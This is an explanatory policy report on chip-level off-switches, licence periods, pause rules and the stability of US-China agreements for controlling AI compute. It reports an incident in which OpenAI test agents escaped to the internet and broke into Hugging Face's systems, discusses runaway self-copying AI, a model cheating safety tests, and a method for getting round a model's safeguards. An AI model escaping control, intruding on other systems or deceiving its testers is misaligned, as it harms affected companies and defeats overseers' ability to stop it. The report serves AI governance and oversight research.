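Keys kept in vaults in several countries are hard to steal but slow to use. The delay matters a great deal if an AI system is doing serious damage and the key holders want to stop the chips it runs on, though it hardly matters for a ruleset that changes every three months. Stopping the chips by mistake could also do serious damage, because they may be running a hospital's diagnostic software.

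### Where a chip off-switch would help

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures governments could use to halt AI work, from tracking chip shipments to closing chip factories, and rates how ready each one is. Its appendix on emergencies gives two examples: an AI system that has escaped its developer's control and is running in a data centre, and an attacker using AI for a large cyberattack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a third, in which a leading developer finds that a standard training method produces power-seeking systems able to develop bioweapons.

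Nobody has good figures for how fast these emergencies would unfold. A cyberattack could probably do most of its harm within hours, and a runaway system might copy itself elsewhere in hours or days. The discovery about training would probably leave weeks to respond, because large training runs take a long time. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie considered whether a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking an AI agreement, and did not find it particularly plausible at the time.

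Barnett and colleagues think shutting down a dangerous system is fairly straightforward technically if it is still confined to data centres. A cooperative owner can cut the power without any special chip. If the system has spread to personal computers, a lock on data-centre chips cannot reach it. Barnett and colleagues are unsure anything could, and suggest research into last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

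A chip off-switch would therefore help most when the system is running on data-centre chips but the owner refuses to stop them, or nobody knows where they are. It is also the less developed option. Barnett and colleagues give data-centre controls their highest readiness rating and on-chip controls their lowest.

### Four delays

The time from the start of an emergency to a full stop has four parts:

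- **Detecting** the problem and working out which chips are responsible.
- **Deciding** whether to stop them.
- **Signing** the necessary message. Holders of fail-closed licences can skip this step, since they stop a chip by declining to sign, but they need signatures to impose a stricter ruleset.
- **Taking effect**, which for a fail-closed chip means waiting for its current permission to run out.

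Tracing the source of an attack can be the slowest part of an emergency shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested escaped to the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, key holders would not have known whose chips to stop.

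Suppose it takes four days to find the source of an attack and one more to decide to stop the chips. With three-month licences, the last chip might stop 95 days after the attack began. With 24-hour licences, it would stop within six days, and with ten-minute licences, in just over five. Most of the benefit comes from cutting the licence from months to a day. Licences shorter than a day help much less unless detection and decision also take minutes, which probably means letting a computer trigger the stop.

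### What the licence period determines

A fail-closed chip stops working when its licence expires, whether renewal was refused or a broken cable blocked it. The licence period is therefore both the longest the chip can run after a refusal and the longest outage it can survive.

Suppose each chip renews its licence only when it expires, and the expiry times are evenly spread. If the licence period is L, the share of chips that have stopped by time t after renewals end is t ÷ L. With 24-hour licences, a quarter stop within six hours, half within 12 and all within 24.

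Renewing licences early protects owners from outages but also slows an emergency stop. A chip that renews its 24-hour licence every hour always has at least 23 hours left. If the issuer refused to renew the licences, all the chips would keep running for 23 hours and then stop over the next hour.

A refusal to renew licences would disrupt large jobs sooner than small ones. If 10,000 chips are training one model and their 24-hour licences expire at evenly spaced times, one chip stops about every nine seconds. The owner can restart the job on the remaining chips, but will keep losing more. A hospital that needs only one chip would have an average of 12 hours to make other arrangements. A developer could avoid the early disruption by renewing all its licences at the same time.

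How long a licence lasts also depends on how heavily the chip is used, because the allowance in *Embedded Off-Switches* counts operations, not hours. A chip that is busy half the time would last twice as long as one in constant use. Each new licence adds to the allowance, so the authoriser would have to limit how many licences a chip could collect in advance.

### From ten minutes to three months

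The main proposals differ by a factor of about 13,000 in how often chips would receive new permission or rules:

| Proposal | What the holders sign | Period | Longest wait for a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | One policy for all devices | About 10 minutes | 10 minutes, if old policies expire |
| *Embedded Off-Switches* | Licences for individual chips | Days | Days |
| Aarne and Petrie | One ruleset for all devices | For example, three months | Three months |

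Dalrymple suggested that policies could change every ten minutes but did not say how long a device could run on an old one. If old policies never expired, an owner could block updates and keep using the device. If they expired after ten minutes, any longer interruption would stop every device that missed an update.

Updating every ten minutes would mean 52,560 updates a year. If one in 10,000 failed, the devices would stop about five times a year, compared with once in 27 years for daily updates with the same failure rate. No committee of states could meet every ten minutes, so the states' computers would have to sign a routine "no change" message.

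This speed is practical only when the same message is broadcast to every device. Separately licensing 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips would require nearly 17 million signatures a second.

Shorter licences can also use up hardware faster. One alternative block in *Embedded Off-Switches* burns a fuse for every licence, and the paper allows 2,000 fuses for five years of daily licences. Hourly licences would need about 44,000. Another block reveals part of a stored secret with each licence, so the paper uses monthly licences for it. A chip that also contained enough blocks with daily licences would still stop within about a day.

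Aarne and Petrie's system is the slowest in an emergency. Every approver would have to sign a stricter ruleset, and an uncooperative owner could keep the old one until it expired, which could take three months if the emergency came just after an update. Aarne and Petrie say approvers could shorten that period if AI development sped up, but the approvers would have to do so before the emergency, because devices already running a three-month ruleset could keep it for the full three months.

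A licence period of about a day looks like the best compromise for chips that are not used in the most dangerous research. A day is short compared with the time people are likely to need to detect a problem and debate it, but long enough to repair many network faults.

### Late stops and wrongful stops

Perez uses escalators to show that even a simple stop button can go unused in an emergency or be misused. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Transit officials in Washington once avoided publicising their stop buttons because pranksters might press them and make riders fall.

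Perez examined 1,213 incidents from a database of harms caused by AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. For physical harms and AI agents, the main gap was the technical means to stop the system, while for most other harms it was the legal authority. This is reasonable evidence that late or missing stops are common, but it cannot show how common wrongful stops are, because the database leaves out cases in which someone shut down a harmless system.

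A sensitive shutdown trigger could easily cause more wrongful stops than justified ones. Suppose a monitoring system raises a false alarm on 1% of days, and a real emergency occurs once in ten years. The key holders would see about 37 false alarms for each real emergency. If every alarm stopped the chips for a week, lawful users would lose about 37 weeks of computing to false alarms in a decade.

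Some systems are also dangerous to stop abruptly. Perez compares them to a chemical plant, where cutting the power can cause the release that operators wanted to prevent. A chip that runs out of allowance in the middle of a job stops whether or not stopping is safe. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. Key holders would need to consider the same risk for every important service on the chips, and they may not know what those services are.

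### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. By midnight both models were unavailable worldwide, according to the R Street Institute.

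The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government did not publish its order or its reasons, as Just Security noted, so outsiders had little evidence for checking the government's claims.

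According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

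The stop took less than seven hours, and full restoration took 19 days. Few checks applied at the start. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export licence applications.

The order used export law to suspend access to two models, and no chip stopped working. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models were unaffected. If the government had instead withheld licences for Anthropic's chips, those models would have stopped too, along with any safety research on the same machines. The order was much narrower, but it depended on the company complying, whereas a licensing system could stop a company that refused.

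### Making a pause easy to start and hard to prolong

One way to separate the two risks is to let a few key holders start a short pause but require many to extend it. This is easy if a legal order imposes the pause, because the pause ends when the order expires. It is harder with fail-closed chips, which stop when their licence expires, so the pause continues unless someone renews the licence.

A chip with a secure clock could solve this by changing the number of signatures it needs. Suppose five states hold keys and the rule depends on how long the chip has been without a licence:

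| Time without a licence | Signatures needed to restart | States that can keep it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 days | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| After 3 days | 2 of 5 | 4 |

Two worried states could stop the chips quickly by refusing to sign. After three days, any two others could restart them, so a longer stop would need four states to refuse.

The usual trade-off between the two abuses still applies each day. After the pause, two states are enough to license a chip that really is dangerous. Routine licences also need four signatures, so accidental failures at two signing offices would stop lawful chips for up to three days.

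Two states could also abuse the rule by starting a new pause as soon as the last one ended. The chip could prevent this by keeping the lower threshold for the next month, but it would then take four states to stop a second emergency in that month. An owner who could speed up the clock could escape the pause.

States could put the same rule in an agreement instead of in the chip. Their signing computers would stop issuing licences when two states asked, then resume after three days unless four voted to extend the pause. This needs no new hardware and is easier to change, but it works only if the other states honour the pause. If ordinary licences needed three signatures, three states that opposed the pause could keep issuing them.

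Existing law has similar limits on emergency powers. Perez writes that the US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own emergency order, lasting up to 60 days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. If the June order had been a three-day pause, it would have lapsed on 15 June unless Commerce had persuaded the State, Defense and Energy departments to agree to an extension. A lapse might have ended an unjustified stop two weeks sooner, or put a dangerous model back online before the new filter was ready.

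### What could keep running

A baseline ruleset would reduce the harm from a wrongful shutdown by exempting some work, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to be technically very challenging in early flexHEG devices.

A simpler option, which Aarne and Petrie suggest, is to apply the approvers' veto only to chips for AI research and development, while deployment chips run under a restrictive baseline that prevents their use for research. This would suit an emergency in which a training method turned out to be dangerous. It would help much less against a system that had already escaped, because running a finished model does not require a training cluster. Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that once dangerous systems exist, restrictions have to cover the use of models as well as training.

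The boundary matters even inside a developer's own data centre. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, not being trained, so a shutdown power triggered only by a large training run would not have covered them, though a power over all research chips probably would have.

Slowing chips is another alternative to stopping them completely. Ma, Forzani and colleagues argue that this gives investigators time, because the AI system must either take longer over its work or switch to a weaker model. In their simulations, performance settled within about 80,000 clock cycles of a change, or 40 millionths of a second on a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second. The command to slow down still has to reach the chip, so a chip that slows down when its licence lapses, as Ansari describes, seems more useful against an uncooperative owner.

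A hospital that used only a fifth of its chip's capacity might hardly notice an 80% slowdown. But 10,000 slowed chips would still do the work of 2,000 at full speed, which could be enough for a cyberattack. Slowing chips therefore seems best as a first response to weak evidence, with a full shutdown available if the evidence becomes stronger.

### Review after a stop

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, shows what a formal process might look like. The bill covers large AI services, not chips, and had not become law by October. It would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to act after an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct by an AI system that killed at least ten people. The order would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would have to report it to Congress.

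The bill would also have the Secretary consider slower and narrower responses when writing the rules, including throttling a model or moving services to a backup system. It would require the company to preserve the model and its records so investigators could later check whether the stop was justified.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. But the order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the request, and the request would be denied automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The order has no expiry date, so a mistaken one could last until the Secretary or a court ended it. That makes these checks weaker than those on a pause that needs fresh approval after three days.

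The definition of an incident could also delay a shutdown. It excludes events during structured testing, and the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test. The agents could continue their attack while lawyers argued about whether the exception still applied once the agents had left the controlled environment.

International key holders would need their own reviewers, with access to the evidence and the power to lift a shutdown. Under the bill, only the company that receives an order can appeal, so a hospital in Malaysia that relied on the company's service would depend on the company to do so. A chip agreement could also give affected users the right to appeal, but their licences might run out before even a quick hearing.

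## Whether rival states would accept and keep a shared system

A right of appeal, like every other safeguard on a shared system, lasts only as long as the major powers stay in the system. A state that can make its own chips can leave, and a state that expects its rival to leave may leave first. In their 2025 report, Aarne and Petrie compare several kinds of agreement based on flexHEG devices and consider which would last.

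### Three kinds of agreement

Under a verification agreement, chips sign statements about the work they have run but never block a job. Under a ruleset agreement, every chip blocks work that the agreed rules forbid. Under discretionary licensing, someone decides case by case whose chips may run. Aarne and Petrie treat licensing as an addition to either of the other two.

| Agreement | Power it creates | Who could abuse it | How it could break down |
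|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | States get evidence of how others use their chips | A state that demands too much evidence, or uses a refusal as an excuse for sanctions | One state breaks the rules, the others follow, and all their chips are free to race |
| Binding ruleset | The signers decide what every chip may compute | A coalition of signers, or one signer with a veto | One state escapes the rules while its rivals' chips still obey them |
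| Discretionary licensing | The issuer can stop a particular owner's chips | The issuer, or a government that controls it | The issuer refuses licences for political reasons, and owners look for other chips |

Verification creates the least power, because an owner can always refuse to share a statement. It could also start with a few states fitting flexHEGs only in the data centres that train the largest models or, if the devices were scarce, using them only to run tests on finished models. But rivals would still worry about secret training elsewhere.

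A ruleset gives states more lasting influence, because no member can rewrite it alone. That would appeal to a country that is strong today but falling behind in AI, and that might otherwise feel pressure to use its military strength before it loses its advantage. A mature ruleset could also make it acceptable to leave most chips untracked. However, the rules must be precise enough for a chip to check, and they would cover technology that even its developers do not fully understand. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect a mixture, in which chips block a few especially dangerous kinds of training and developers share verifiable test results for other powerful models.

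Discretionary licensing is the mechanism most open to abuse, even if no one abroad holds the keys. If each government licensed the chips on its own territory, no rival could switch them off, but each government would gain a new power over its own companies and critics.

### Escaping the rules while keeping a veto

The worst failure of a ruleset starts with a secret. Suppose states A and B must both sign any change to the rules, and A finds a flaw in the firmware that frees its chips:

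1. A trains forbidden models for several weeks while B's chips keep to the limit.
2. B discovers this and proposes lifting the limit for everyone.
3. A refuses to sign, so B's chips go on obeying the old rules.
4. B has to find its own way around the mechanism, which may take months.

If state A cheated on a verification agreement, state B could start training on the day it discovered the cheating. A would gain only the time before discovery. This is the main reason Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable. They also think fear of being left behind could stop major powers from accepting a ruleset at all.

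The danger depends on the type of flaw. If A had to open each enclosure and tamper with the chip inside, the work would be slow and inspectors might notice. A software flaw could free a very large number of chips at once.

An exit right might help. Each state's chips could accept that state's own signature on a message lifting the rules, but only after 30 days' public notice. B would then be about a month behind instead of many months. But any state could leave for any reason, which would make the ruleset more like a verification agreement with a waiting period.

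If a verification agreement collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately start a race using the most dangerous methods. Such an agreement could therefore be less likely to collapse than a ruleset but no safer. For example, a verification agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing and a 30% risk of catastrophe afterwards would have an overall risk of 1.5%, the same as a ruleset with a 10% chance of collapsing and a 15% risk afterwards.

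A ruleset would also be the more stable choice if a state could gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a state could do this, but their doubts become less reassuring as AI research speeds up.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie test these ideas with a simple game between two states or blocs. It has five inputs:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state.
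- Winning an AI race is worth W.
- Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe.
- The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is d.
- If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability p.

The expected value of breaking the agreement first is therefore W × (1 − d) × p. If this is less than 1, each state does better by keeping the agreement, as long as it expects the other to keep it too.

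Suppose winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo and the first to defect has a 75% chance of winning. Defection is then worth 1.5 × 0.75 × (1 − d) = 1.125 × (1 − d) times the status quo, which is less than 1 when d is above 11.1%. Aarne and Petrie round this threshold to 10% in their main text, although at exactly 10% defection is still worth slightly more than the status quo.

In general, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 1 − 1 ÷ (W × p) to deter a defector. The table shows this threshold for other inputs. Where the threshold is zero, any risk is enough.

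| Value of winning (W) | p = 50% | p = 75% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% | 63% |
| 10 | 80% | 87% | 89% |

The columns show why fast detection is valuable. If B can respond almost at once, p stays close to 50%, and the agreement holds at W = 1.5 even if neither side is worried about catastrophe. If A can escape a ruleset that still binds B, p might be closer to 90%, and the agreement then holds only if the risk of catastrophe is above 26%.

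The rows are a bigger problem, because nobody knows how much governments value winning. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cares mainly about keeping what it has would be near 1, while one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would be between 2 and 10. At the upper end, almost no realistic level of risk would keep a state in the agreement.

### Questioning the assumptions

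The estimate of risk is also uncertain. Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous and could also cause a great-power war. That is reasonable, but the model depends on what governments, rather than researchers, believe. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. A government that put the risk at 1% would keep the agreement only if the first defector's chance of winning were below about 67%.

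Several of the model's simplifications also make agreements look more stable than they probably are:

- **Losing is as bad as catastrophe.** Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 11% threshold rises to 20%.
- **The agreement removes all the risk.** If a 5% chance of catastrophe remains while both sides comply, keeping the agreement is worth only 0.95, and the threshold rises to about 16%.
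- **Each state trusts the other to stay.** Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, which is well above the threshold. Breaking the agreement first is worth 0.9, and being second is worth 0.3. If both break it at once and have equal chances, each gets 0.6. A state should then defect if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival is about to.

The last assumption seems the most important. Two states could both prefer the agreement and still abandon it out of suspicion, and a false alarm could be as damaging as a real violation. Verification therefore has to reassure honest members as well as catch cheats.

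In the model, any violation also ends the agreement. Real states could respond to a small violation by demanding more inspections, and a state that got caught could accept them to rebuild trust. But if states discovered one secret data centre, they would wonder how many others existed.

### What the leader and its rival would each want

If one state is already ahead, agreeing to a shared system is harder than keeping to it. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race, puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and values winning at 1.5 and an equal agreement at 1. Racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, which is more than the agreement. Its rival would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08, perhaps in trade.

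Rivals may also want different promises, and Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds. A balance-of-power guarantee stops the leader from getting too far ahead, for example by capping the size of training runs, giving each bloc a veto over new ones, or requiring the leader to share its best models. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader continue but forbids it to develop technology that would threaten other states, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

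The leading state would much prefer the second, because it could keep most of the benefits of its lead. The trailing state has good reason to insist on the first while it still has bargaining power, because it might be too weak to object by the time an unforeseen weapon became possible. Checking that nobody was developing such a weapon could also mean monitoring a country's entire research system.

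Sharing models may be the most promising compromise. The leading country could install a model on flexHEG devices in the other country. The devices would be set up to prevent anyone from copying the model or removing its safeguards, and to prevent the leading country from taking it back. The other country could then use the model privately without depending on the leading country's goodwill, at least until it needed new chips.

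### Powers that a shared key does not divide

Even if the signing rule were perfectly fair, one state could still control the supply of chips. A state cut off from that supply could keep running its existing chips, but its share of computing power would shrink quickly as the other state added more. Suppose two states start with equal computing power, and one doubles its total every year while the other gets no new chips. After three years, the state without new chips has one-ninth of their combined computing power, even if it still has an equal vote on the rules.

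The chipmaker also controls the drivers, the software that lets a computer use the chip. A shared licensing key does not let anyone else write or sign Nvidia's drivers. Chips would normally keep working without driver updates, and most would keep working without repairs because AI chips rarely fail. But if a new compulsory ruleset worked only with a newer driver, an owner who could not get that driver would lose the use of the chip when the old rules expired. The agreement should oblige the chipmaker to supply any software that a ruleset needs, or let owners keep the old rules until it does.

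The government of the country where a chip is located can seize it or cut off its electricity without anyone's signature. Chinese companies had to keep most of their Nvidia H200s outside mainland China, so another government could stop those chips. Physical possession also gives a state time to attack the enclosure in its own laboratories, so moving chips home protects the owner from foreign pressure but makes cheating easier.

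A state that can make chips could also leave the agreement by going back to making them without flexHEGs, and the agreement itself could not prevent this. Aarne and Petrie think the exit would be gradual enough for others to react. They note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that members could keep it that way by dividing production among themselves. China is spending heavily to end its dependence, so it would need to see a large benefit in the agreement before accepting such a division. Threatening to cut off supply could also encourage a rival to leave. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation.

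### Older chips and missing chips

An agreement would also have to deal with chips made without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records and government registries. Inspectors would then visit registered chips at random to check nobody had moved them into a secret cluster. Manufacturers might be able to recall some of these chips and fit them with flexHEGs. Gaming GPUs could probably stay exempt, because a company or government that bought enough of them for frontier training would attract attention.

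Aarne and Petrie expect a chip census to achieve very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of large companies own most of the chips. That seems too optimistic for China, because a manufacturer's records show only the first buyer, which may have been a smuggler's shell company. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is more than six times the 100,000 chips that O'Gara and colleagues gave as an example of frontier scale. The Chinese government would have to find and declare these chips itself, perhaps in return for a promise that nobody would punish their owners.

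Uncontrolled old chips become less of a problem as they wear out and fall behind newer ones. Developers with more computing power should usually have more capable models, which they could use to defend against weaker ones, so an agreement may not need to control every old chip. But better training methods would let the same chips produce more dangerous models.

Missing chips are a harder problem for a verification agreement than for a ruleset or licensing, because a state can move chips to a secret data centre and say it lost them. Under a ruleset, the missing chips would still block forbidden work unless someone had broken the mechanism. Under licensing, the issuer could refuse to renew the chips' licences.

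A false claim is believable only if chips do sometimes go missing. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, as in Avellar and Grunewald's example, a state with a million chips would scrap about 4,500 a year. If it reported 20,000 failures, inspectors would have good reason to question the figure. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so a state could not just claim to have thrown them away. They would also have devices record when they were switched off, because an owner might tamper with them during that time.

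### Inspectors and the nuclear comparison

This work would need an international body. In Aarne and Petrie's plan, it would set a standard for flexHEG devices, oversee their production, keep the registries and decide which chips the agreement covered. Its inspectors would make random visits to data centres and chip factories, and check that chipmaking machines were where their owners had registered them. National intelligence agencies would independently look for secret data centres and probably report what they found.

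Other proposals combine inspection with restrictions on outsiders. Aarne and Petrie cite O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) when discussing arrangements in which member states follow common safety rules and jointly limit what non-members can get. Ansari describes a similar plan by Belfield, which includes an international AI agency, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI. A group of allies would be easier to set up than an agreement that included China. But if the group used its chip supply to pressure China, Beijing would see it as the existing export controls enforced by more countries.

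The usual model for inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Uranium and advanced chips both have civilian and military uses, and both come from a small number of expensive facilities that inspectors can watch. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out two important differences. First, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a computation leaves no physical trace on a chip. Second, inspectors can estimate how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb and plan their visits around that, but nobody can predict AI progress well enough to schedule inspections this way.

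Chips can record their own use, which gives them an advantage over uranium, but the records would have to survive attacks by the state being inspected. Ansari thinks the right standard is the nuclear one, where the aim is to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, not to make tampering impossible.

The nuclear agency also works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor. A verification agreement for AI chips would have much the same limits. A binding ruleset or a shared off-switch would go well beyond what states accept in nuclear inspection, so the nuclear example is much better evidence that they might accept verification than that they would accept shared enforcement.

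### What Washington and Beijing have said

Public positions in 2025 were not encouraging. JD Vance expressed doubts about a pause, and China questioned Nvidia over the H20. Relations improved somewhat in 2026, but the two governments' announcements were mainly about talking to each other.

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the White House and China's State Council, except that the American one used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American proposal left out chip export controls. Omitting them probably made agreement easier, but they are one of the strongest powers a shared system would have to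 deal with.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

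On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its new licensing rule for chip exports to five countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called such restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule. China objected to American control over trade between other countries, which suggests that it would object even more strongly to an American licensing key.

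The summit went ahead anyway, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

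None of these commitments requires a shared key, but verification could make some of them more useful. If one government warned another that a model had tried to cheat its safety tests, the second government might suspect that the warning was a trick to slow it down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that signed records from a flexHEG device could support the warning. They also consider putting the devices in drones to prove that a human has to approve certain decisions. That idea is much more speculative, partly because a country at war might replace the chip with an unrestricted one.
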